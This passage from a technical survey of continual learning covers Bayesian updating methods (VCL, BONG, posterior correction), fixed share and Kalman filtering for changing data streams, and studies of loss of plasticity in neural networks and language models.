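Kessler and colleagues tested whether VCL fails because a Gaussian with independent weights is too crude. They used *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC), which samples parameter settings from a posterior by simulating a particle moving across the loss surface. Given enough time, the samples follow the true posterior. HMC is too slow for most networks, so they ran their experiments on five toy tasks that each involved separating two classes of points in a plane, using a network with a hidden layer of 10 units.

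After the first task, they ran 20 chains of 10,000 samples each. HMC requires the prior density at every point it visits, which samples alone don't provide, so they fitted a Gaussian mixture to the samples and used it as the prior for the second task. They repeated this for each later task. Unlike VCL's single Gaussian, the mixture can have several peaks and represent dependence between weights.

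Training on all five tasks together gave an accuracy of 1.0, so the network was large enough to learn them all. But in an experiment with 10 random seeds, it still forgot when the tasks came one after another. The results were not much better than those of single-head VCL and clearly worse than those of multi-head VCL. A second set of toy tasks gave similar results.

Kessler and colleagues attribute the failure to the fitted mixture density, which they think removed probability from regions of parameter space needed for the next task. They checked that the HMC chains had converged and that networks drawn from the mixture did as well on the current task as the HMC samples.

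This can happen even though the mixture passes those checks. Suppose the networks that can also solve the second task hold one millionth of the posterior after the first. On average, 200,000 samples would include only 0.2 such networks, so the fitted mixture has little or no information about them. Their absence has no visible effect on accuracy in the first task. Yet exact updating could easily recover them. If they predict 100 examples of the second task almost perfectly while all other networks guess between two labels, their odds rise by a factor of about 2^100, or 10^30.

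The experiment shows that a richer approximation isn't necessarily enough, even for a very small network, but it doesn't refute exact updating. The second task's prior was already a fitted density, so from then on HMC sampled from the posterior of a different problem. Exact updating would have ended with the same posterior as joint training, which solved every task.

### A better update for each observation

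In *Bayesian Online Natural Gradient (BONG)* (2024), Jones, Chang and Murphy proposed a faster way to update a Gaussian after each observation. VCL has to run an inner optimisation that balances fit to the new data against a KL term, which keeps the new Gaussian close to the old one. BONG drops the KL term and takes a single step from the old Gaussian along the *natural gradient*, which measures distance by the change in the distribution rather than in its parameters. Dropping the KL term doesn't alter this step, because the term's gradient is zero at the old Gaussian. The prior still influences the result because the learner starts from the old Gaussian and takes only one step.

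With a full covariance matrix Σ, the update is

$$\Sigma_t^{-1}=\Sigma_{t-1}^{-1}-G_t \qquad\quad \mu_t=\mu_{t-1}+\Sigma_t\,g_t$$

where g_t and G_t are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of the new observation's log probability, averaged over the old Gaussian. For linear regression, g_t is x_t(y_t − x_tᵀμ_{t−1})/σ² and G_t is −x_t x_tᵀ/σ². Substituting these gives exactly the recursion for linear regression described earlier. Jones and colleagues prove more generally that BONG is exact for *conjugate* models, in which the posterior always has the same mathematical form as the prior.

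Neural networks aren't conjugate, so Jones and colleagues tested BONG on a network with 57,722 parameters, using the first 2,000 MNIST images. They approximated the precision matrix of its weights by a diagonal matrix plus one of rank 10. The best version replaced the network with a linear approximation around the current mean at each step. It slightly outperformed a similar method that takes several steps per image, and took about 5 seconds instead of 37. Rank 10 also worked better than rank 1, which suggests that keeping more of the dependencies between weights helps.

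However, the images came from a fixed distribution, so the experiment measured how fast the network learned, not whether it forgot. This kind of online learner also makes an approximation after every image, 2,000 in total, compared with five for VCL on Split-MNIST. Each approximation therefore has to be more accurate to keep the total error small.

### Penalising changes in outputs

Another approach is to protect the network's predictions directly. The learner stores some old inputs and, while training on a new task, penalises changes in its outputs f on them:

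$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{stored}}\lVert f_\theta(x)-f_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2$$

The parameters can then move far if these outputs stay the same. In the earlier one-weight example, moving w from 4.6 to −4.6 would change the output probability from 0.99 to 0.01 and incur a large penalty. But the penalty covers only the stored inputs.

Bayesian versions of this idea are called *function-space* methods. FROMP chooses which past examples to store and matches the network's outputs on them. S-FSVI uses a variational objective like VCL's but measures the KL divergence between distributions over functions. Kessler and colleagues compared both with VCL on Split-MNIST and on Split-FashionMNIST, which has images of clothing instead of digits. The network had to choose among all ten classes:

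| Method | Stored images per task | Split-MNIST accuracy (%) | Split-FashionMNIST accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCL | 0 | 33.0 | 32.8 |
| VCL with coreset | 200 | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| HIBNN | 0 | 85.5 | 43.7 |
| FROMP | 200 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| S-FSVI | 200 | 92.9 | 80.6 |
| ProtoCL | 200 | 93.7 | 82.7 |

The function-space methods do much better than VCL with the same number of stored images, so the gain doesn't come from storage alone. VCL's results with a coreset are noisy, though, with standard errors of 17 to 19 points. HIBNN stores no images. It keeps separate heads and uses the one with the least uncertain prediction, which works well for digits but not for clothing.

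Kessler and colleagues' own method, ProtoCL, limits Bayesian updating to a part of the problem where it can be exact. A network trained by gradient descent turns each image into a short list of features, and the learner keeps a Gaussian posterior over the average features of each class. The updates are exact only while the features stay fixed, but the features change as the network trains, so ProtoCL also retrains on stored images.

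All these methods do much worse on harder images. On Split-CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, FROMP reached 48.9 percent accuracy, S-FSVI 50.9 and ProtoCL 55.8. S-FSVI took about 12 hours to train and ProtoCL about 6 minutes. With 100 classes, S-FSVI reached 20.0 percent and ProtoCL 24.0.

### Posterior correction

Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, derives the exact term that VCL leaves out. Let ℓ_i be the loss on item i. The current approximation q_t contains only a simplified version of each old loss, $\hat\ell_i$, such as a linear or quadratic function of the parameters. The next approximation should then be the q that minimises

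$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell_{t+1}] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,q_t) + \sum_{i\le t}\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ell_i-\hat\ell_i\big]$$

The first two terms are VCL's objective with the sign reversed. The sum corrects for the difference between the old losses and their simplified versions, which matters when q moves away from q_t. With this correction, the learner gets the same approximation as if it had fitted all the data at once. This is still only the best approximation to the exact posterior within the chosen family, such as Gaussians with independent weights.

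The earlier example of an unknown mean, with measurements of 2 and then 5, shows how the correction works. Suppose the learner stores only its estimate and always assumes a variance of 1. After the first measurement, the estimate is 1, which is correct. For the second, the learner minimises ½(5 − m)² + ½(m − 1)² and gets 3, because it still assumes a variance of 1 even though the first measurement reduced the variance. The correction adds another ½(m − 1)², which moves the minimum to 7/3, the exact Bayesian answer.

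The extra term penalises changes in the old prediction and doesn't contain the old measurement. Khan shows that this holds for any linear model with squared loss and a fixed-variance Gaussian, so in that setting the correction is exactly an output-matching penalty. For a neural network, the correction has a second term, which multiplies the old prediction's error by how far the network departs from a linear function. Matching outputs alone therefore misses part of the correction wherever the old predictions were wrong.

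More flexible approximations need less correction. A linear model with squared loss needs none if the approximation uses a full covariance matrix, so exact linear regression can discard its data. For networks, the formula specifies what a compressed posterior is missing, but computing the full correction requires the old data because it depends on the true old losses. Khan suggests replaying some past examples as a less demanding alternative to a full covariance matrix.

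Approximate posteriors can also become too rigid to learn from new data. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes this problem in networks whose weights take only two values. The learner stores a probability for each weight's sign, and on long streams these probabilities approach 0 or 1 until the signs almost never change. A 2025 method by Bonnet and colleagues limits the build-up of certainty by aiming for a posterior based on only the most recent batches. It multiplies in the likelihood of the new batch and divides out that of the oldest.

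For example, if every batch favours one sign by 1 nat, the odds after 1,000 batches are e^1000 to 1, and it takes 1,000 equally strong contrary batches to bring them back to even. With a window of 20 batches, it takes only 10, but the learner deliberately forgets everything older than the window.

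## Exact updating when the data source changes

A learner can do exact Bayesian updating and still predict badly. Kessler and colleagues show this with a learner that estimates the mean of a Gaussian from one measurement at a time. The first 110 measurements come from a Gaussian with mean −1, and the next 110 from one with mean 1, but the learner's model assumes that the mean never changes. Its estimate is correctly close to −1 after the first half, but after the second half it is close to 0, which is wrong for both halves.

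Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. After t measurements, the posterior variance is 1/(t+1) and the posterior mean is

$$\mu_t=\mu_{t-1}+\frac{y_t-\mu_{t-1}}{t+1}$$

Measurement t moves the estimate about 1/t of the way toward the measured value. When the source changes, the estimate is about 2 too low, but measurement 111 raises it by only about 0.02. It would take about 2,100 measurements from the new source to bring the estimate within 0.1 of the new mean. The posterior variance doesn't depend on the measured values, so the learner also becomes more certain with every measurement. After 220 measurements, the posterior standard deviation is 0.067, and both true means are about 15 standard deviations from the estimate.

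In another version of the example, 20 measurements come from the first source and 200 from the second. The estimate ends near 0.81, which is much worse for the first task than for the second.

Kessler and colleagues call this forgetting, although an exact learner forgets nothing under Sanati and colleagues' definition. This learner does lose the order of the measurements, because it stores only their number and the posterior mean. The order doesn't matter if the mean is fixed, but a model that allowed the mean to change would need it.

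### The regret bound on a changing stream

The regret guarantee holds throughout. Kakade and Ng's bound for linear regression, applied to this stream, limits the learner's regret against a fixed mean of 0 to ½ ln 221, or 2.7 nats. But a fixed mean of 0 is a poor predictor here. A comparator that switched from −1 to 1 when the source changed would lose 110 nats less on average, or half a nat per measurement.

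The obvious Bayesian reply is that the model was wrong and should have allowed for a change. Suppose the learner's model has one mean before some unknown time and another mean after it, each with the same prior as before. There are 220 possibilities for the time of the change, including "never", and the learner gives them equal weight. Its regret against the comparator that switches is then at most

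$$\ln 220 + 2\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\ln 111\right)\approx 11.1 \text{ nats}$$

The first term is the extra loss incurred because the time of the change is unknown, and the rest comes from learning two means. The learner still updates exactly, but over a larger model class. It keeps a separate posterior for the earlier mean, so it can still answer questions about the first half.

### Fixed share

A model with one change fails if there are two, and a list of all possible sequences of changes soon becomes too long to handle. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, found a method that allows any number of changes and needs only one weight per predictor. They divide the stream into segments and compare the learner with the best predictor in each segment. Their method, *fixed share*, adds one step to the Bayesian mixture:

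$$\tilde w_{i,t}=w_{i,t-1}\,\frac{p_i(y_t)}{q(y_t)}\qquad\quad w_{i,t}=(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_{i,t}+\frac{\alpha}{N}$$

The learner applies Bayes' rule, then takes a fraction α of every weight and divides the total equally among all N predictors. No weight can fall below α/N, so a predictor that has done badly for a long time can recover quickly.

Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, describe fixed share as exact Bayesian updating over sequences of predictors. The prior draws the first predictor at random and, in each later round, draws a new one at random with probability α. With N predictors, there are N^T such sequences over T rounds, but the learner only needs the total weight of the sequences that currently use each predictor. The method is the plain mixture when α = 0 and learns nothing when α = 1, because every round then starts from equal weights.

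The regret proof is the one for the plain mixture, which keeps a single term of the sum. A sequence with k switches has a prior weight of at least N^−(k+1) · α^k · (1−α)^(T−k−1), so

$$\text{Regret}\;\le\;(k+1)\ln N+k\ln\frac1\alpha+(T-k-1)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

The three coin models from earlier assign heads probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In an example stream of 1,000 tosses, the first 500 include 100 heads and the last 500 include 400. Switching from the 0.2 model to the 0.8 model halfway through gives a total loss of 500.4 nats. The best single model, the fair coin, loses 693.1 nats, and the plain mixture loses 694.2. The mixture satisfies its regret bound of 1.10 nats against the best single model, but it loses 194 nats more than switching does. With α = 0.001, fixed share loses at most 10.1 nats more than switching. Each switch adds ln 3 + ln 1,000, or about 8 nats, to this bound.

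After the change, the plain mixture keeps forecasting close to 0.2 for about 150 tosses and then moves to 0.5. The 0.8 model would need about 1,660 tosses to take the lead, compared with about ten under fixed share. Koolen and de Rooij also point out that a plain mixture can never do better than the best predictor on its list, so on a changing stream the best fixed predictor's performance is an upper limit as well as a benchmark.

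The bound depends heavily on the switching rate. With α = 0.1, the bound for the coins rises from 10 to 110 nats, because the learner keeps reserving probability for switches that don't occur. Koolen and de Rooij describe versions that learn the rate or lower it over time. *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* (Bousquet) also gives a way to tune the rate automatically, with only as much extra loss as learning the bias of a coin.

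When fixed share redistributes weight, it does not favor predictors that did well earlier. If the stream alternates between two predictors out of a million, every return adds a loss of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, on top of the loss from the switch itself. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, reduce this loss by sharing weight according to the average of all past posteriors instead of equally. If each of the two predictors dominated about half of the past, the 13.8 nats fall to ln 2, or 0.7. The learner only needs to store the running average of its past weights.

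### Parameters that drift

A neural network's parameters may need to change gradually, and there are too many settings to list. Titsias, Galashov and colleagues (2024), in *Kalman Filter for Online Classification of Non-Stationary Data*, assume that the weights w of a linear model drift a little before every observation:

$$w_t=\gamma\,w_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;\sigma_w\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here ε_t is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 and σ_w² is the prior variance. With γ = 1 the weights never change, and with γ = 0 they are new in every round. The *Kalman filter* is exact Bayesian updating for such a model when the noise in the targets is also Gaussian. Before each observation, it moves the posterior slightly back towards the prior:

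$$\mu\leftarrow\gamma\mu\qquad\quad \Sigma\leftarrow\gamma^2\Sigma+(1-\gamma^2)\sigma_w^2 I$$

It then updates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ as in ordinary Bayesian linear regression.

In Kessler and colleagues' example, a filter with γ = 0.999 would soon give each new measurement a weight of about 4.3 percent, regardless of how long the stream had run. After the mean jumped to 1, the estimate would come within 0.1 of the new mean in about 72 measurements instead of 2,100. By measurement 220, the estimate would be about 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

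SGD with a small constant step size does almost the same thing. With a step size of 0.05, its estimate would end at about 0.99 on average. SGD gives recent data more weight, which was a defect in the earlier example, where the mean didn't change. Here that weighting is an advantage, and the exact learner's model doesn't allow it.

If the source never changes, this speed is a disadvantage because the filter's estimate stays noisy. Its regret against the correct fixed mean grows by about 0.011 nats per measurement. Over a million measurements, that is about 11,000 nats, compared with about 7 for the learner that assumes a fixed mean. Choosing γ therefore requires a guess about how fast the source changes.

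Titsias and colleagues learn γ from the data. Before each Bayesian update, their method takes a gradient step on γ to raise the probability that the model gives to the new observation. They tested this on an artificial series of 3,058 measurements whose mean jumped seven times. The learned γ fell well below 1 at the jumps, causing the learner to discard much of its old estimate, and then rose again. It sometimes also fell in response to outliers. Fixing γ at 1 gave much worse predictions.

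For image classification, they applied the filter to the last layer of a network. This is no longer exact, since class labels aren't Gaussian, and the features also change if SGD trains the rest of the network. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, either shuffled or arranged as ten tasks of ten classes each. The scores are *online accuracy*, the share of images that the learner classified correctly before training on them:

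| Learner | Shuffled images (%) | Ten tasks in sequence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on fixed features, γ = 1 | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| Filter on fixed features, γ = 0.999 | 9.1 | 31.9 |
| Filter on fixed features, learned γ | 11.2 | 33.3 |
| Filter on trained features, γ = 1 | 17.2 | 47.4 |
| Filter on trained features, γ = 0.999 | 16.2 | 53.0 |
| Filter on trained features, learned γ | 17.3 | 53.5 |
| SGD | 16.3 | 49.5 |

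The filter does worse when it assumes drift at a fixed rate on the shuffled images, where nothing changes, or no drift on the sequence of tasks. With trained features, assuming no drift on the task sequence makes it worse even than plain SGD. The learned γ is the best or close to the best in every case. Titsias and colleagues also tested the method on predicting the locations of about 37 million photographs, presented in chronological order, and a learned γ did better than any fixed value.

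These scores measure only adaptation. When γ falls at a task boundary, the filter lowers the probabilities of the earlier classes, which helps on a stream where those classes don't return. Titsias and colleagues treat catastrophic forgetting as beyond the scope of their work.

### Misspecification when nothing changes

Exact updating can also lead to bad predictions when the source stays the same, if the model is wrong. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen studied such a case in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017). Their linear regression models assumed the same amount of noise in every observation, but only some of the observations were noisy. As more data arrived, the posterior shifted to increasingly complex models that predicted badly.

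The mixture bound still held, but it limits only the log loss of the averaged forecast, not its squared error, which was high. An average of many poor models can have a low log loss because the averaged distribution can fit the uneven noise better than any single model does.

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η below 1:

$$p_\eta(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid\theta)^{\eta}\,p(\theta)$$

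With η = ½, each observation counts half as much as in standard Bayesian updating. The method chooses η from the data, based on how well individual models drawn from the posterior predict the next observation, rather than how well their averaged prediction does. This makes the learner more cautious about complex models.

This remedy wouldn't solve the changepoint problem, however, because it discounts all observations equally, and old observations should count for less than new ones after the source changes. With η = ½, the 220 measurements would count as 110, and the posterior would be wider but still centred near 0.

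### Average error as the goal

Fixed share and the Kalman filter retain old information only as far as it helps prediction. Kumar and colleagues build the same principle into their objective for continual learning, which is to maximize long-run average performance with limited computation per step. For a forecaster, log loss can measure performance.

Under this objective, a learner may forget even material that returns, as long as it can relearn it quickly. Kumar and colleagues compare this learner to a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language but can pick it up again for a year-long project. The learner can also gain from predicting what will return. For example, questions about ice cream come back every summer, so it makes sense to keep that knowledge through the winter.

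Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the objective, an average over an infinite future, doesn't depend on performance over any finite stretch. A learner that performs badly for its first 10,000 steps gets the same score as an otherwise identical one that performs well from the start. A regret bound for a fixed number of rounds would reflect the difference.

Lanzillotta and colleagues use the same objective to ask when old data help. As described earlier, they compare a learner that trains on all tasks so far with one that starts afresh on each task. Suppose each task lasts N steps. Let C be the total extra error that a learner accumulates on a task before it settles down, and let I be how much worse the learner trained on all tasks is once both have settled. The benefit of training on all tasks, per step, is then

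$$\text{error}_{\text{fresh}}-\text{error}_{\text{all}}=\frac{C_{\text{fresh}}-C_{\text{all}}}{N}-I$$

The head start is a one-off gain, so it matters less in longer tasks. The term I, which they call *instability*, is a cost in every step, because the learner has settled on a compromise between the tasks. If I is positive, the two effects cancel at the *critical task duration*:

$$N^*=\frac{C_{\text{fresh}}-C_{\text{all}}}{I}$$

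For example, suppose the fresh learner makes 60 extra mistakes while it learns a task and the learner trained on all tasks makes 15, but afterwards the learner trained on all tasks makes 3 more mistakes per 100 steps than the fresh one. The critical duration is then 45/0.03 = 1,500 steps. If I is zero or negative, as it can be when the tasks agree, training on all tasks doesn't become harmful however long each task lasts.

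The derivation is simple and assumes little beyond both learners settling down. How large I is in practice is an empirical question. Lanzillotta and colleagues used three benchmarks: CLEAR, with photographs of ten classes that changed gradually between 2004 and 2014; MD5, a series of five unrelated image collections; and MT10, ten simulated robot tasks. The table gives average accuracy during training, or the success rate for MT10:

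| Benchmark | Steps per task | Starting afresh (%) | Training on all tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 3,000 | 46.5 | 68.1 |
| CLEAR | 12,000 | 64.1 | 73.2 |
| MD5 | 3,000 | 47.0 | 43.0 |
| MT10 | 500 | 51.4 | 27.4 |

Old data helped where the tasks were similar and hurt where they weren't. On CLEAR, the benefit fell by more than half as the tasks became longer but didn't turn into harm, which is consistent with an instability close to zero. On MD5 and MT10, training on all tasks was already worse at the shortest duration tested. None of these three benchmarks therefore showed the crossing from benefit to harm.

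Experiments with modified CIFAR-10 photographs tested the formula more directly. In each task, the researchers either scrambled some of the pixels or reassigned some of the labels. Old data was less beneficial at every duration when the tasks differed more, and its benefit declined roughly as 1/N, as predicted.

The best strategy can also lie between keeping all past data and keeping only the current task. In a simulation, Lanzillotta and colleagues let the ideal parameters take a random walk from task to task and trained a learner on only a window of recent tasks. The best window was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, 17 when it lasted 10 steps, 2 at 100 steps and 1 at 1,000 steps. Under their theory, it is better to keep everything if the ideal parameters stay within a bounded region, and to keep only the current task if they move steadily in one direction.

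Lanzillotta and colleagues prove their results on drift and windows for quadratic losses, but for deep networks they have only experiments. They assume that the learner knows when a new task begins, and they don't account for the memory needed to store old data. These benchmarks also omit a learner that keeps its old parameters but not its old data, so the experiments can't separate the value of the two. They claim only that full retention isn't always best for average error, and they accept it as the right standard where memory matters for other reasons.

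### Retention and the Bayesian ideal

The arguments against full retention mostly object to assuming that the source never changes. Lanzillotta and colleagues themselves interpret training on all tasks as a prediction that future tasks will resemble past ones. Kessler and colleagues' learner makes the same assumption, and its estimate near 0 is the same kind of compromise. If the data are drawn from the learner's model and prior, including its model of how the source changes, no learner has a lower expected log loss than one that updates exactly. Keeping more old data can't raise that expected loss, because the posterior weights them by how informative they are about new data.

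This defence also has a weakness, because someone can always blame the prior after a failure. As Kessler and colleagues note, a learner on a stream can't check in advance whether its model suits tasks it hasn't seen. But it can hedge by using fixed share, whose predictors may themselves be learners. For example, one could run a network trained on all tasks alongside one that restarts on each task. The combined learner could then rely on the first network early in each task and on the second later. With tasks of 3,000 steps and α = 1/1,500, the two switches this requires per task add at most about 18 nats of loss per task, or 0.006 per step. The second network also requires extra computation.

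Limited computation is the stronger objection to exact updating, and a better prior doesn't remove it. Kumar and colleagues point out that a learner with unlimited resources could do perfect Bayesian inference and would have no reason to forget. They describe a forecaster of electricity prices in a world with only two seasons, each with its own fixed rule. A large network can learn both rules and stop learning. A network too small to hold both does better by relearning each rule when its season arrives, even though the rules never change and its designer may know they will return.

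## Networks that lose the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity adds to a learner's total loss even when old tasks never return, whereas forgetting those tasks does not. This is because a learner that loses plasticity does worse on each new task than on the one before. Suppose a stream consists of 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no tasks of 100 rounds each. A learner that erases itself before every task makes 5 mistakes on each, or 5,000 in total. A second learner starts out equally well but makes, on average, 0.02 more mistakes with each new task. It makes about 25 mistakes on the last task and about 15,000 in total, three times as many as the learner that erases itself.

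The earlier estimate of regret from relearning, cT/n, assumed that each new block adds the same regret c. When a network loses plasticity, c rises from block to block, so regret against a comparator that switches with the tasks grows faster than linearly in T until c reaches its maximum. Static regret may not reveal the problem. The best fixed predictor would make about 50 mistakes on each of these tasks, so the second learner's static regret is about −35,000.

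### Warm starts

A network can learn worse after earlier training even if the data source never changes and no data are lost. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained models on half of a set of images until they converged, and then on the whole set. They compared these "warm-started" models with ones that began from random parameters and trained on the whole set from the start. The table shows accuracy on unseen CIFAR-10 photographs:

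| Model | Optimiser | Random start (%) | Warm start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 18 layers | SGD | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| ResNet, 18 layers | Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| Simple network, 3 layers | SGD | 39.0 | 37.4 |
| Simple network, 3 layers | Adam | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Logistic regression | SGD | 40.5 | 39.6 |
| Logistic regression | Adam | 33.8 | 33.3 |

The warm-started ResNets had lost some ability to generalise, although they fitted the training images as well as the others did. A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to cause this loss. Logistic regression was barely affected because its loss function is convex, so the starting point mainly determines how long training takes rather than where it ends.

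Some step sizes and batch sizes closed the gap, but training then took about as long as it did from scratch. The final parameters in those runs correlated little with the warm start, which suggests that training had erased what the network learned in the first phase.

Ash and Adams found a better remedy, which they call *shrink and perturb*. Before each new round of training, it multiplies every parameter by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise. In a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms, halving all the parameters divides the outputs by eight. The network's top answer for each input stays the same but gets a lower probability, and new data can change the predictions more easily.

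### Two thousand tasks

Dohare and colleagues tested a much longer series of tasks. Each task was to tell apart two classes, such as cats and houses, drawn at random from the 1,000 in ImageNet, so later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones. For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and was then tested on 200 others. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reported that accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network.

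A second experiment ruled out forgetting as the explanation by continuing to train the network on all the old images. The 18-layer network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time. Up to 40 classes, it was more accurate than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes, but by 100 classes it was 5 percent less accurate. Earlier learning can therefore help at first and hurt later, so an experiment with only a few tasks may miss the harm.

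Their own remedy, *continual backpropagation*, adds one step to ordinary training. It keeps a running score of how much each hidden unit contributes to the next layer:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here h_i is the unit's output and w_ik are its outgoing weights. Periodically, the algorithm gives the unit with the lowest score new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit has no effect on predictions until gradient descent changes its outgoing weights. Because its score also starts at zero, the algorithm exempts it from replacement for a fixed number of updates. On CIFAR-100, the algorithm replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates and eliminated the loss of plasticity.

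On the ImageNet tasks, continual backpropagation also kept its accuracy. On the 5,000th task, it reached its best accuracy in ten passes through the data, while a freshly initialised network needed about 125, although their final accuracies were similar. Regret would reflect this difference in speed, but a test at the end of each task would not. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) warns that the two measures can also disagree in the other direction, because a high error at the start of each task can raise the average error even if the network ends every task equally well.

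Two simpler methods, a penalty on large weights and shrink-and-perturb, also preserved plasticity on the ImageNet tasks. On shuffled digit images, networks lost much more plasticity with Adam than with plain SGD.

Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported in July that Sutton, a co-author of this work, had left John Carmack's company Keen to build AI that learns in real time. In a podcast with his co-founder Khurram Javed, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which goes beyond what the published results establish. Dohare and colleagues, Sutton among them, write that the algorithm in its current form doesn't tackle forgetting, because its score measures only how useful a unit is for current data. A unit that was essential for an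 old task may therefore be the first one replaced. They suggest a score with a longer memory, but leave it to future work.

### Language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same effect in GPT-style models in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* These models predict the next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. They trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that converts tokens into vectors. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. The cycle then restarted with fresh English text, for up to 48 cycles in total.

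After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded its loss on unseen Vietnamese text during training, and discarded the copy. They measured the area under this loss curve, which is roughly proportional to the total log loss the model would incur if it predicted each stretch of Vietnamese before training on it. A larger area therefore means higher regret. They reset the optimiser before each task, so any deterioration came from the network's parameters.

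Training on other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually got worse, however. The 5- and 12-million-parameter models did so immediately after the first cycle, and the 83-million one after the seventh. To locate the turning points more precisely, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested more often, smoothed the results and took the minimum of each curve. They then fitted a power law, where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins:

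$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{\,0.8269}$$

Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula gives the following values, of which the last two lie far outside the range of the experiments:

| Parameters | Tasks before decline | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 4.5 | 22 billion | 4,500 |
| 314 million | 138 | 690 billion | 2,200 |
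| 1 billion | 360 | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 1,800 | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) partly tests the power law. A model with 1 billion parameters did worse after fine-tuning if it had been pretrained on more than 2.5 trillion tokens, while a 7-billion-parameter model showed no such effect up to 3 trillion. Both results fit the power law, but the result for the larger model would also fit any onset beyond 3 trillion tokens. The smaller model also did worse on general reasoning and question answering, so forgetting may explain part of the decline.

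The effects in the multilingual experiment were small. The largest model's area fell by a little more than 1.5 percent before it began to rise, and the 53-million-parameter model's area fell by 0.5 percent. Differences in how much each language helps with Vietnamese often hid the decline. Small percentages can still add up to a large regret. If the average loss were 3 nats per token, a 1 percent increase would add 150 million nats over 5 billion tokens.

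Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale alone can't prevent loss of plasticity. The power law supports this for models that never stop learning, but it is less worrying for models that train once. Efficient training commonly uses about 20 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio a model of any realistic size would finish training long before the predicted decline. The models most at risk are small ones with very long training runs and those that keep learning for years.

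The three smallest models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt switches between languages are not the whole cause. Sudden change does seem to speed up the decline. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its initial performance after 475 billion tokens with the mixture, compared with 320 billion with abrupt switches. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, likewise found that blending each task gradually into the next greatly reduced the loss of plasticity on four artificial benchmarks.

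### Searching for a cause

Researchers have proposed several causes, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured three of them:

- **Growing weights.** Large weights can slow down learning. But the 106-million-parameter model kept getting worse from the eighth cycle to the twentieth while its average weight shrank.
- **Dormant units.** These have very low activity compared with the rest of their layer. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95 percent of units were dormant. In the 12-million one, which lost the most plasticity, their share stopped rising after the fifth cycle while performance continued to fall.
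- **Attention heads.** These components select which earlier tokens to use. A *collapsed* head concentrates on very few tokens, and a *lazy* one spreads its attention almost evenly. Collapsed heads became more common in the 53-million-parameter model but less common in the 106-million one.

None of the three matched the decline in every model, and the researchers found no single cause.

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) prove in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* that gradient descent can't escape from two kinds of trap, which explains why a damaged network doesn't simply repair itself. The first is frozen units, whose gradients are zero, as in the earlier one-parameter network that never moved. The second is cloned units, which have the same incoming and outgoing weights. They receive the same gradients and remain identical, so the network behaves as if it had only one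 of them. Training tends to produce such redundancy because simple, compressed features often generalise well. Random noise can separate the clones, and in small networks a single slightly noisy step was enough to start separating them.

Real training rarely produces exact clones. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies near-clones in a network with two ReLU units. The first task needs only one direction, so training turns both units towards it. The second task requires them to separate. If the angle between them is δ, only a fraction δ/π of inputs activates one unit and not the other, and only those inputs can drive the units apart. On the others, *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, brings the units closer.

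With step size η, batch size b and weight decay λ, the number of separating inputs the network can expect to meet before the angle vanishes is about

$$\frac{b\,\delta}{\pi\lambda\eta}$$

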